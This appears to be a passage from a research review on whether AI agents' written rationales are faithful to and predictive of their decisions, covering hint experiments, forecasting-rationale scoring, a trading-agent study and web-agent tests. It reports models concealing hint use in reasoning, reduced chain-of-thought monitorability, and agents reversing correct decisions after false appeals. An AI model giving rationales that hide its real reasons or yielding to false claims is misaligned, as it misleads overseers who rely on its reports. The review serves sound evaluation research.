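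A baseline model predicted success from features such as the length of the rationale, the agent's confidence and its consistency across attempts. Adding a score for how closely the agent's choices followed the decisive information raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.935. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result applies to finding the right file, not to repairing the fault.

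Removal tests can also mislead when either of two factors is enough to produce the same choice. Suppose the purchasing agent would choose B either for its delivery record or for its position in the file. Removing only the delivery figures or swapping only the rows would not change the choice, because the other factor would still be enough. Each test would suggest that the agent ignored something it had used. To detect this, the shop would have to change both at once.

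Even when the decision does change, the shop learns only that the agent used the information. Jia makes no claim about the model's internal reasoning, and an agent can depend on the delivery figures while writing a rationale about price. To test the rationale, the shop has to change the decisive figure and check whether the rationale changes too.

### When the agent has to explain itself

All these tests assume that the agent would decide the same way if nobody asked for a rationale. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* with 20 language models that chose between pairs of gambles. They prompted the models for the choice alone, with one brief sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation.

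One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average payoff should take it. The researchers also turned the gains into losses, reversed the order of the options and replaced the stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs. They had each model answer every version ten times, then measured how closely its choices correlated with those of an agent that always maximises the average payoff.

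Asking the models for an explanation changed their choices, and longer explanations were not always better. Most of the conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, moved closer to the payoff-maximising pattern when they gave a one-sentence explanation, but often moved back when they gave a mathematical one. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from the pattern with both kinds of explanation. Models trained for mathematical reasoning changed less. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think shifted noticeably when asked for a mathematical explanation.

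Ge and colleagues suggest that a mathematical explanation may make a conversational model wordier without making it more rational. They did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it. The prompts mentioned the answer letter before the explanation, so in many replies the visible explanation probably came too late to influence the choice. If so, the request for an explanation changed the decision, perhaps by making the prompt resemble a different kind of task.

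The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the option with the higher average payoff isn't always the better choice. For example, a shop that would go bankrupt without $3,500 should take the certain money. The results still show that requiring a rationale can change the decisions it is meant to explain. If a shop starts requiring rationales and its agent's orders improve, the scores may describe only how the agent behaves under that requirement. Prompt changes, such as those that raised scores in the trading study, can cause the same problem because new instructions can alter the decisions as well as the rationales.

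The shop can test whether asking for a rationale changes the agent's choices by giving the agent the same files several times with the request and several times without it. If the choices differ, scores from explained orders won't apply to unexplained ones. The shop could then require a rationale for every order, including those it doesn't plan to audit, or use a separate model to summarise the trajectory afterwards. The summary wouldn't affect the decision, but it would be the second model's account rather than the agent's.

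### Faithfulness and decision quality can come apart

An unfaithful rationale can still help predict whether a decision is good. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Qwen3-8B's reasoning on the factual questions, it became much better at spotting wrong answers. A model that misremembers an album or a date while explaining itself probably knows little about the subject, which is a reason to doubt its answer whether or not the reasoning caused it. The purchasing agent's invented price trend could be a warning sign in the same way, even if the agent chose B for its position in the file. Deleting the trend would remove that warning without changing the purchase.

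A faithful rationale can report a bad decision. Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong option, so a response that openly followed the metadata was faithful but wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint in nine out of ten influenced responses. Acknowledgement lets an auditor find the cause of the error and remove it, but a score that simply rewarded it would be high for these wrong responses.

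Across Young's 12 models, those that were more accurate without hints also tended to be more faithful with them. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. More capable models may be better at both, and a comparison between models doesn't show that a given model's faithful responses are more often right than its unfaithful ones.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

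Defenders of reasoning text reply to the hint experiments that a model can copy an answer from the metadata without writing anything down. They argue that a long calculation is different, because the model may have to write intermediate results and read them back to reach the answer. The text is then part of how the model makes the decision, so it should be harder to leave out what matters.

The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's findings on Astra give it some support. The company saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary or unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This conclusion is cautious, but it rests on a lack of evidence and comes from the model's developer.

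Young reports that in earlier experiments, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task. This fits the reply, since a model that needs its reasoning should go wrong when someone corrupts it, but it doesn't settle the matter.

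The need for written reasoning can't explain the spread in Young's own results. All five text hints were about equally easy to follow, but acknowledgement rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4%. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to the models' own past answers. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

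A long reasoning trace is also poor evidence that the model needed it. The system card for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Longer traces did not close the gap, perhaps because a model can write at length about a problem it could have solved without writing. As models improve, they may be able to do more tasks without written reasoning, so tasks that now force an agent to show its working may stop doing so.

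Even when reasoning is necessary to reach an answer, it helps only if the scorer can follow it. Tu and colleagues had six judges assess 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, which are likely to require such reasoning. Five of the judges became less accurate when they saw the working. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.0% and Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%. The judges often accepted wrong answers even though the working may have contained the mistakes that produced them.

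The shop can test whether its task needs written reasoning by making the agent choose without any, including a hidden chain of thought. Choosing between A and B takes little more than multiplying a late-delivery rate by a stockout rate, so a good model might do just as well without writing. The rationale could still be accurate in that case, but the agent wouldn't need it to be accurate to choose well. Planning a year of orders from fifty suppliers would probably be harder without written reasoning. If the agent's choices in that task became much worse without it, the shop would have better grounds for reading the text as part of the decision.

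## Human forecasters: explanation scores against accuracy

To test whether high-scoring rationales go with good decisions, researchers need many decisions whose results they can check, and forecasting tournaments provide them. Participants estimate the probability of events such as a missile launch or a resignation, and many write a rationale. The outcome is usually known within weeks or months. Many people answer the same question, so researchers can compare forecasters directly.

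### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, associates with having no information.

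Forecasters can expect the lowest, and so best, score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

A single score still depends heavily on luck. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and a forecaster predicts 10%. The forecaster scores 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the other time, although the judgement was perfect each time. The average is 0.09, which matches the formula b(1 − b) that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives for always predicting the correct base rate, b.

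Raw scores also depend on the questions. As *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out, people who choose their own questions can get better scores by picking easy ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, therefore compare each forecast with the crowd:

accuracy of a forecast = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

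The crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people. If the crowd's forecast is 60% and a forecaster says 80%, the forecaster scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't.

The researchers also measure each forecaster's accuracy over a season. For each question, they average the person's daily Brier scores and compare the result with other people's. They then average these comparisons across questions.

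### Sixty patterns and one score

The data come from a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues kept the first rationale each person wrote for each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

The researchers defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. In a preregistered plan, they predicted whether each pattern would go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither. The patterns fall into six families:

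| Family | Example | What the scorer looks for | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | Confirmation Bias | Evidence for one outcome and no search for evidence of others | Negative |
| Analytical reasoning | Statistical Reasoning | Use of past cases or data, such as a base rate | Positive |
| Alignment and discipline | Forecast and Rationale Align | A probability that matches the text | Positive |
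| Evidential sourcing | Source Credibility and Reliability | An assessment of how far to trust a source | Positive |
| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | Dialectical Reasoning | Factors that point to different conclusions | Positive |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | Guessing | A statement that the forecast is mainly a guess | Negative |

GPT-4o received the question, the rules for settling it, the forecaster's probability and the rationale. It scored every pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

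To combine these scores into one, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that predicts accuracy from the patterns. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. LASSO also penalises large weights, so it minimises:

average squared error + λ × sum of the absolute weights

If λ is 0, this is ordinary regression. As λ rises, a pattern keeps its weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, and the weights of the others fall to exactly zero. The researchers first dropped ten patterns that very rarely appeared. Of the remaining 50, 19 kept a nonzero weight in the model for single forecasts.

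In that model, a rationale with average scores on every pattern gets −0.045. Scoring one standard deviation above average on Forecast and Rationale Align adds 0.023, and scoring one standard deviation above average on Extreme Confidence subtracts 0.019. A rationale that is one standard deviation above average on both patterns and average on the rest therefore gets −0.041.

Weights fitted to outcomes can reflect chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, Karvetski and colleagues split the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights learned from the other four.

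The weights are not a guide to writing a good rationale, because each one measures only what a pattern adds after the model accounts for the others. Two similar patterns can therefore have weights with opposite signs. Extreme Confidence has a negative weight, but Inevitable or Impossible, which also covers language that treats an outcome as certain, has a positive one.

### Patterns close to coherence and grounding

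Forecast and Rationale Align is the pattern closest to coherence. It requires the probability to favour the outcome that the text treats as most likely, and to match the uncertainty the text expresses. Someone who wrote that peace talks would almost certainly fail, then gave them a 60% chance of success, would meet neither requirement.

This pattern had the largest positive weight for both single forecasts and forecasters, which is evidence that agreement between reasons and decisions carries some information about accuracy. It is weaker evidence about coherence scores based only on contradictions within a text.

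Fact Based is the pattern closest to evidence grounding. It applies when most of a rationale's statements include verifiable details, such as dates, data or named reports. But GPT-4o had no sources to check these details against, so invented details could count as much as real ones. Fact Based rationales tended to go with higher accuracy, but the pattern got no weight in either model, probably because other patterns already carried the same information.

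The study can't show whether assessing sources helps, because Source Credibility and Reliability appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales and the researchers dropped it. They kept Source at Face Value, which covers uncritical use of a source, but predicted that it would correlate with higher accuracy because any source should be better than none. No pattern corresponds to goal stability, since all the forecasters had the same goal.

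The scores were fairly robust to the choice of model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, the composite did slightly worse on single forecasts and slightly better on forecasters. Scoring each pattern in a separate call made a much bigger difference. On a sample of 500 rationales, GPT-4o matched its earlier score only 59.6% of the time, and it found clear evidence of a mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 of them. Separate calls can help an auditor detect halo effects, but this result shows they can also make a judge worse.

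### Single forecasts and averages

Karvetski and colleagues compared their composite with older text analysis, which mostly counts words in categories such as emotion or time. An earlier study, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), used such methods to show that top forecasters more often weighed conflicting perspectives and cited comparison classes, which are past cases of the same kind. When a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, for example, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another began to establish a base rate by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

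The 2026 study put both sets of features through the same LASSO procedure. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| | Sixty-pattern composite | Older text analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (55,463) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecasters over a season (1,770) | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Of the 23 individual patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 correlated in the expected direction. So did 34 of the 36 that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy.

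The correlations are higher for forecasters than for single forecasts largely because averaging reduces the effect of luck. Suppose skill accounts for 4% of the variance in the accuracy of single forecasts and luck for the other 96%. A perfect measure of skill would then correlate with the accuracy of single forecasts at √0.04, or 0.2. In an average over 20 unrelated questions, the variance from luck falls from 96 to 96/20, or 4.8, while the variance from skill stays at 4. Skill then accounts for 4/8.8, or 45%, of the variance, and the same measure correlates with the average at √0.45, or 0.67.

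Karvetski and colleagues' follow-up analysis shows this happening with real measures. It used 990 forecaster records, each covering one person in one season, and learned the weights from the season before. The average correlations were:

| Measure | With single forecasts | With forecasters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of a forecaster's updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
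| Pattern score averaged over a forecaster's rationales | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Pattern score of the individual rationale | 0.16 | – |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor of who will forecast well, which fits the view in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) that forecasting skill is a stable trait. But even past accuracy is a weak predictor of how accurate any one forecast will be. The individual pattern score best predicted the accuracy of single forecasts, so its low correlation partly reflects how hard that accuracy is to predict.

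A correlation of 0.19 is still weak for judging one decision, because the score and accuracy share 3.6% of their variance. If the shop's orders behaved like the forecasts and both measures followed bell curves, 37% of the orders in the lowest-scoring tenth would turn out better than the median order. A gate that blocked that tenth would stop many orders that would have worked out well.

Luck lowers any correlation with outcomes, so the score may track the quality of decisions better than it tracks their results. But nobody measured the quality of these forecasts separately, so the correlation of 0.19 could also mean that luck mattered less and the score tracks quality less closely.

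### Poor forecasters are easier to find

The composite was better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by score into nine equal groups and calculated the average accuracy of each. They then did the same for forecasters. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the first group to the last within each third of the ranking:

| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
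|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The rows use different scales, but in both, accuracy rises most steeply among the lowest explanation scores. Above the lowest third, a higher score is of very little help in predicting the accuracy of a single forecast. The shop would do better to use such a score to flag weak rationales for review than to choose between two good ones.

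The researchers found the same limit when they tried to improve the crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only the ten or twenty with the highest scores. Choosing forecasts by their individual rationale scores did little to improve the median, which already reduces the influence of extreme forecasts. Choosing forecasters with high average scores or good track records worked better.

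### People reward length

In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated one another's rationales for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They used a checklist from the tournament's training, which recommended steps such as finding comparison classes and considering other perspectives. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

The average rating correlated with single-forecast accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the pattern composite on the same rationales. Among 141 forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

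Ratings were much more closely related to length. They correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which rises more slowly as a rationale gets longer. In this sample, the same measure correlated with single-forecast accuracy at −0.03, so length is almost no help in picking the better of two forecasts. Length was more closely related to forecasters' average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.24 in the main analysis.

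Schwartz et al. (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, had already found similar biases. Forecasters favoured comments that mentioned business dealings or material things, although these comments were no more useful.

Disagreement between raters doesn't explain the weak link between rationale scores and accuracy. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. Averaging that many gives a reliability of about 0.84, which should have cancelled most of the individual noise. The averaged scores therefore mostly reflected a preference that the raters shared, and length was a large part of it.

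The comparison favored GPT-4o in two ways, however. Only GPT-4o was given the forecaster's probability, so the human raters couldn't check whether it matched the text or was too extreme. The composite's weights were also fitted to earlier outcomes, while the human ratings were used without any fitting. The gap of 0.16 therefore doesn't show that a language model evaluates rationales better than a person does.

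### New questions and new forecasters

GPT-4o might have learned from its training data how events between 2011 and 2015 turned out. If so, it could have given better scores to rationales that pointed to the right answer. Karvetski and colleagues tested this with 42,809 rationales from a separate study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023.

The forecasters in this study estimated the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of an unknown quantity instead of giving a probability. The researchers adjusted five pattern definitions to suit this format, kept the old weights, and ranked the forecasts on each question by accuracy.

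The composite correlated with accuracy at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, slightly below the original 0.19 and 0.51. Memorised outcomes therefore can't account for most of the original result. However, the new study had only 24 questions, so the test was narrower than it looks from the number of rationales.

Human ratings tracked accuracy better this time. Participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts, and the average rating correlated with single-forecast accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the composite. At the forecaster level, the composite still had the higher correlation, 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings. Participants again gave longer rationales higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings and the square root of the word count.

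The study doesn't establish why people did so much better on single forecasts than in the tournament, because the raters, the instructions and the type of question all changed. The two measures correlated at only 0.26, so each contained information that the other lacked. Combining them with the best weights would raise the correlation for single forecasts to about 0.22.

### From people to AI agents

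People wrote all the rationales in these studies. A person who can't explain a forecast may write something short and vague, while a language model can produce a detailed, well-organised paragraph for almost any answer. Patterns that reveal careless reasoning in people's rationales might therefore not reveal it in a model's.

The shop would also need outcomes to learn the weights from. The scores in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* and similar systems come from rubrics whose designers didn't fit them to outcomes. The correlations of 0.19 and 0.51 are evidence for a fitted combination of patterns, not for an average of the qualities a designer thinks are important.

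The tournament forecasters wrote their rationales before this scorer existed, so they couldn't have tailored them to it. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues do describe an experimental condition in which forecasters expected graders to judge how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. But unlike an agent in a feedback loop, no forecaster could keep revising a rationale until GPT-4o gave it a high score.

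A randomised experiment within the tournament shows that pattern scores can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who received training in probability with 199 who didn't. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, after adjustment for length. The two groups were almost equally accurate, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from training. The five patterns had little or no weight in the fitted composite score, so the result is a stronger reason to doubt scoring agents on recommended techniques than to doubt the composite.

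No published study appears to have applied the same sixty patterns to rationales written by AI. The nearest equivalent is *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which compares risk estimates from a human panel with those from panels of language models. An LLM judge labelled every rationale for 11 patterns, such as hedging and starting from a baseline. The human rationales averaged 234 characters and those from a GPT model averaged 736. The GPT panel used every pattern more often than the human panel, by an average of 26.4 percentage points. The patterns explained only about 2% of the variance beyond what the panel and the task explained.

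A judge is more likely to find a pattern in a longer text, so weights learned from people's short rationales could raise or lower an AI agent's score simply because the agent writes more. Before using such a score, the shop would have to fit new weights to its own agent's rationales and test them on later orders with known results.

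## AI agents: rationale scores against results

The tournament forecasters were people. For AI agents, the most direct comparison of rationale scores with results comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, whose agents invested imaginary money in real past markets. The scores had almost no relationship to the results. But luck has a large effect on investment returns, so tasks with known right answers are also worth examining.

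### The trading study

The researchers built 35 scenarios from 12 quarters between late 2021 and September 2025, including the falling market of 2022. In each scenario, two or three agents built on GPT-5-mini read a memo about the previous quarter and argued over which of the available stocks to buy. The simulation then held the resulting portfolio for a quarter. GPT-5 scored the agents' arguments on the four properties used in RAudit, with instructions to ignore profits and the accuracy of predictions.

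The researchers measured results by total return and by the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts return for risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns

If a safe asset earns 4% a year, a portfolio that earns 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when the standard deviation of its returns is 12%, and 0.25 when it is 24%.

The main analysis covered 210 runs from three experiments. Each experiment ran all 35 scenarios twice, once with an ordinary debate and once with a change to the debate, which gave 105 pairs. The researchers compared scores with results across all the runs. They also checked whether the run with the better score in each pair had the better result. These are the correlations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published figures:

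| Comparison | Observations | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and Sharpe ratio | 210 runs | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Score and return | 210 runs | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.16 |
| Change in score and change in Sharpe ratio | 105 pairs | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.18 |
| Change in score and change in return | 105 pairs | 0.01 | −0.18 to 0.20 |

All these runs used the same model, so the study compares that model's decisions with one another. A shop that wants to block individual orders needs this kind of evidence.

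### How much the null result can rule out

The intervals treat every run as independent, but each of the 35 scenarios appears six times, and several scenarios share a quarter. Correct intervals would therefore probably be wider. In the worst case, if the 210 runs contained only as much information as 35 independent ones, the first interval would be about −0.27 to 0.40. Even the original, narrower interval includes 0.19, the correlation that Karvetski and colleagues found for single human forecasts.

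The market also drowned out most of what the agents did. Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1.65 across all runs, but the difference between two runs of the same scenario had a standard deviation of only 0.41. If the two runs in a pair vary independently, the share of the variance that comes from differences between them is:

(0.41² / 2) / 1.65² = 0.03

The other 97% of the variance in the Sharpe ratio came from the quarter and the available stocks. So even a perfect measure of how well the agents chose within each scenario would have a correlation of only √0.03, or about 0.17, with the Sharpe ratio across all runs. The paired comparison is fairer because both runs face the same market, and it also showed no relationship between rationale scores and results.

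The scores barely varied. Their standard deviation was 0.023, and the lowest of the 210 was 0.73, slightly above the average of 0.72 that agents got with the most basic prompts. The analysis therefore includes almost no low-scoring rationales. Among human forecasters, the link between explanation scores and accuracy was strongest at the bottom of the scale, so this analysis could easily miss a similar pattern in agents.

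Some of the remaining variation may be noise. Two runs of the same scenario differed in score by about as much as two runs picked at random. The agents may have reasoned better in one run than the other, or GPT-5 may have given similar arguments different scores. Scoring the same arguments several times would help separate these possibilities.

The agents may also have remembered how some stocks performed, since the scenarios use past data that the models could have seen in training. An agent could then pick a stock it remembered doing well and justify the choice with an unrelated figure from the memo. That would weaken the link between rationale and return in this simulation but not in a live market.

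The study therefore provides good evidence against a strong link between this score and quarterly results, at least among rationales that already score well. It can't rule out a weak link. It also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that good reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for good returns. Testing whether good reasoning is necessary would require results from cases where the reasoning is bad.

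One comparison suggests that high scores accompanied poor decisions. The average score in the 210 runs was 0.84, just below the 0.85 that the scorer's instructions describe as "strong reasoning with minor weaknesses". The portfolios from those runs returned an average of 2.1% a quarter, while putting the same amount into every available stock (equal weighting) would have returned 4.5%. Across a larger set of 455 runs, the agents beat equal weighting only 33% of the time. Equal weighting is hard to beat, but it requires no analysis, so agents that usually do worse are gaining little from theirs.

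The researchers also correlated scores with results for individual roles. For an agent specialising in company valuations, the correlation with the Sharpe ratio was −0.29 over 126 runs. For an agent specialising in risk, the correlation with return was 0.22 over 152 runs. The researchers call the second result non-significant in the text, but their table gives p = 0.006. In the main analysis, the risk agent's scores correlated with return at only 0.04. The researchers selected the two larger correlations from several possible subgroups, and the two have opposite signs, so neither is a sound basis for a rule about which agents to trust.

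### What better-scoring prompts changed

The researchers compared the basic prompt with two more detailed ones. The causal prompt made the agent separate correlation from cause and state its assumptions. The enriched prompt added a fuller role and numbered claims linked to evidence.

The average score rose from 0.72 with basic prompts to 0.84 with enriched prompts. Most of the gain came from evidential support. Causal alignment also rose, from 0.70 to 0.87, as did consideration of alternatives, from 0.79 to 0.89. Logical validity, the property closest to coherence, fell from 0.87 to 0.82.

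The researchers acknowledge that the prompts and the scorer use the same rules about causal claims, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to the scorer's instructions.

To see whether the decisions improved too, the researchers averaged the portfolios of three agents, without a debate, in all 35 scenarios:

| | Basic | Causal | Enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the quarter | 4.16% | 4.63% | 4.08% |
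| Sharpe ratio | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Volatility | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 9.60% | 9.33% | 8.29% |
| Cash not invested | 8.13% | 7.51% | 16.99% |

The paper reports that the causal prompts "significantly increased return and Sharpe". Its table shows only that the p-values for these differences are between 0.01 and 0.15, so it is unclear whether they meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The table compares four set-ups on eight measures, which makes 48 possible pairwise comparisons. If the set-ups didn't differ, about seven of those would be expected to fall below 0.15 by chance. The claimed benefit is worth testing in a larger study, but it isn't established.

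The enriched prompts reduced risk, with p-values below 0.01 for both volatility and the largest fall. But they also doubled the share of money that agents left in cash. The invested share dropped from about 92% to 83%, which alone would reduce volatility from 0.21 to about 0.19. Holding more cash can therefore explain most of the reduction in risk, without any better choice of stocks. The researchers note that holding cash is also easy to defend in a debate, so a scorer that rewards well-defended arguments may favour it whether or not it suits the investor.

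### Results can change without the score

Two of the experiments changed the debate itself. In one, a macroeconomic agent and a technical agent, which looks for patterns in prices, each proposed a portfolio and then revised it. If the portfolios became much more alike, a program made the agents revise again and limited how far each could move from its original proposal.

This raised the average Sharpe ratio by 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.27. The average reasoning score changed by only 0.001. The researchers think the technical agent had been abandoning useful information to agree with its partner. In a similar experiment with a third agent, the gain was 0.04 and could have been due to chance, so the benefit may depend on the particular team.

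In the other experiment, agents whose causal reasoning scored below 0.8 received criticism and had to revise their arguments. The overall score rose by 0.012, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, a drop that could also be due to chance. The researchers suggest that technical analysis relies on patterns that may predict prices without explaining them. An agent that adds a causal story to such a pattern might score higher without gaining a better basis for its trades.

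Together, the experiments suggest that this score misses the loss of useful disagreement within a group, which affects results. Each agent's argument can still be sound on its own. In a longer debate between four agents, their cash shares started between 10% and 50% and converged to between 55% and 61%, while their reasoning scores barely changed.

The portfolio can also fail to match the argument for it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the macroeconomic role and GPT-5-mini handled risk and the final decision, 10 of 17 runs had coherent reasoning but inconsistent allocations. Scoring only the text would miss this failure.

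### Web agents and known facts

In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents on decisions with a right answer. The agents reviewed suspicious edits on a copy of Wikipedia, handled refunds and possible fraud in an online shop, and moderated a forum modelled on Reddit. The first page often pointed to the wrong decision, and the agent had to open other pages to find the decisive facts. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checked the customer's order history.

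Eight models each attempted up to 115 tasks. Each task had a list of facts that a sound explanation should include, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the agent's reasoning against this list from 0 to 1. A separate program scored the decision, giving 1 for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 otherwise. For instance, sending a fraudulent order to a human reviewer scored 0.8 if the best action was to reject the order.

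The researchers also repeated the tasks with hints about where to look. These are the average scores without hints and the average change with them:

| Task | Reasoning score | Decision score | Change in reasoning with hints | Change in decisions with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 36.7% | 53.9% | +4.6 points | 0 |
| Shop refunds and fraud | 31.2% | 41.2% | +7.7 points | +11.4 points |
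| Forum moderation | 26.3% | 64.9% | +6.2 points | +7.9 points |

Forum moderation had the lowest reasoning score but the highest decision score. Sakib and colleagues emphasise that the decision score was higher than the reasoning score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task type. But the two scores use different scales, which weakens this comparison. For example, an agent that chose between two suppliers by tossing a coin would be right half the time, even if its explanations contained none of the relevant facts.

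Two types of forum task give stronger evidence that good decisions can come with poor explanations. When agents had to check a claim against an image, their reasoning scores averaged 1.5% but their decision scores averaged 64.2%. With so low an average, fewer than 4% of the explanations can have scored 0.4 or more, so most of the credit for decisions must have gone to runs whose explanations scored below 0.4. The gap probably arose because the agents could see only the text of each page, not the images. They seem to have chosen the right action from other clues or by luck.

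On tasks that depended on a user's posting history, reasoning scores averaged 5.0% and decision scores averaged 70.8%. A shop could see the same pattern if most orders should go to supplier B. An agent that always chose B would usually be right without learning anything about deliveries, and would fail when circumstances changed.

Agents could also get the facts right and still take the wrong action. Among the shop tasks, their reasoning scored highest (42.0%) on customers who received their goods and then disputed the payment with their bank, but their decisions on those tasks averaged only 42.5%. Agents often recognised the fraud but chose the wrong response, such as failing to request further evidence. On tasks about customers who used goods and then returned them, reasoning was worse (36.2%) but decisions were much better (73.5%), because the pattern on the customer's profile directly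 indicated the right response.

The same agents faced the same tasks with different instructions, so the effect of the hints can be compared within each model. With hints, both reasoning and decisions improved on the shop and forum tasks. On the Wikipedia tasks, reasoning improved but decisions didn't improve on average, and five of the eight models made worse decisions. Sakib and colleagues suspect that the hints helped agents find facts that contradicted a plausible article but didn't help them decide what to do about the conflict. The gains may be overstated on all three sets of tasks, because the researchers used the better result from two kinds of hint for each comparison.

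The judge scoring the reasoning saw the correct decision as well as the facts, so it may have given higher scores to explanations that reached that decision. That would make reasoning and decisions look more closely related than they were. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.92 on 100 tasks. But when GPT-5.1 replaced DeepSeek as judge on a sample, the two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 on forum tasks, 0.68 on Wikipedia tasks and 0.62 on shop tasks. These are the better figures from two attempts.

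Another test had users appeal against agents' decisions. Some users who had been correctly penalised falsely claimed to be innocent. The GPT-5.1 family, labelled GPT in the results, reversed 60% of its correct decisions, and Gemini reversed 52%. When the original decision was wrong and the appeal contained real evidence, agents almost never corrected it. Qwen-3 32B often accepted the evidence and admitted its mistake but didn't lift the ban or issue the refund. A scorer who read only that reply could give it full marks for grounding, even though the wrong decision still stood.

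### Comparing models and comparing decisions

A rationale score can be useful for choosing between agents and useless for choosing between one agent's decisions. More capable models may write better explanations and make better choices for separate reasons. In this invented example, the shop has divided each agent's orders into halves by rationale score:

| | Average score, lower half | Good orders, lower half | Average score, upper half | Good orders, upper half |
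|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.55 | 60% | 0.65 | 60% |
| New agent | 0.75 | 80% | 0.85 | 80% |

Across all the orders, higher scores go with better decisions. The shop could use the new agent's higher average score as a clue that it is the better agent. But blocking the new agent's lower-scoring orders wouldn't improve its results, because those orders are as good as its others.

A score can also track results within each agent but not across agents. Each agent's more careful rationales might go with its better orders, even if a third agent writes excellent prose and chooses badly overall. Comparing the agents' averages would then hide the relationship within each agent.

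If general ability raised both reasoning and decision scores, the two should rise together across the eight models that Sakib and colleagues tested. The averages in their main results give correlations of about −0.36 for Wikipedia, −0.19 for the shop and 0.44 for the forum. These show no consistent relationship, but eight models are far too few to estimate the correlations well. The 95% interval for the forum runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

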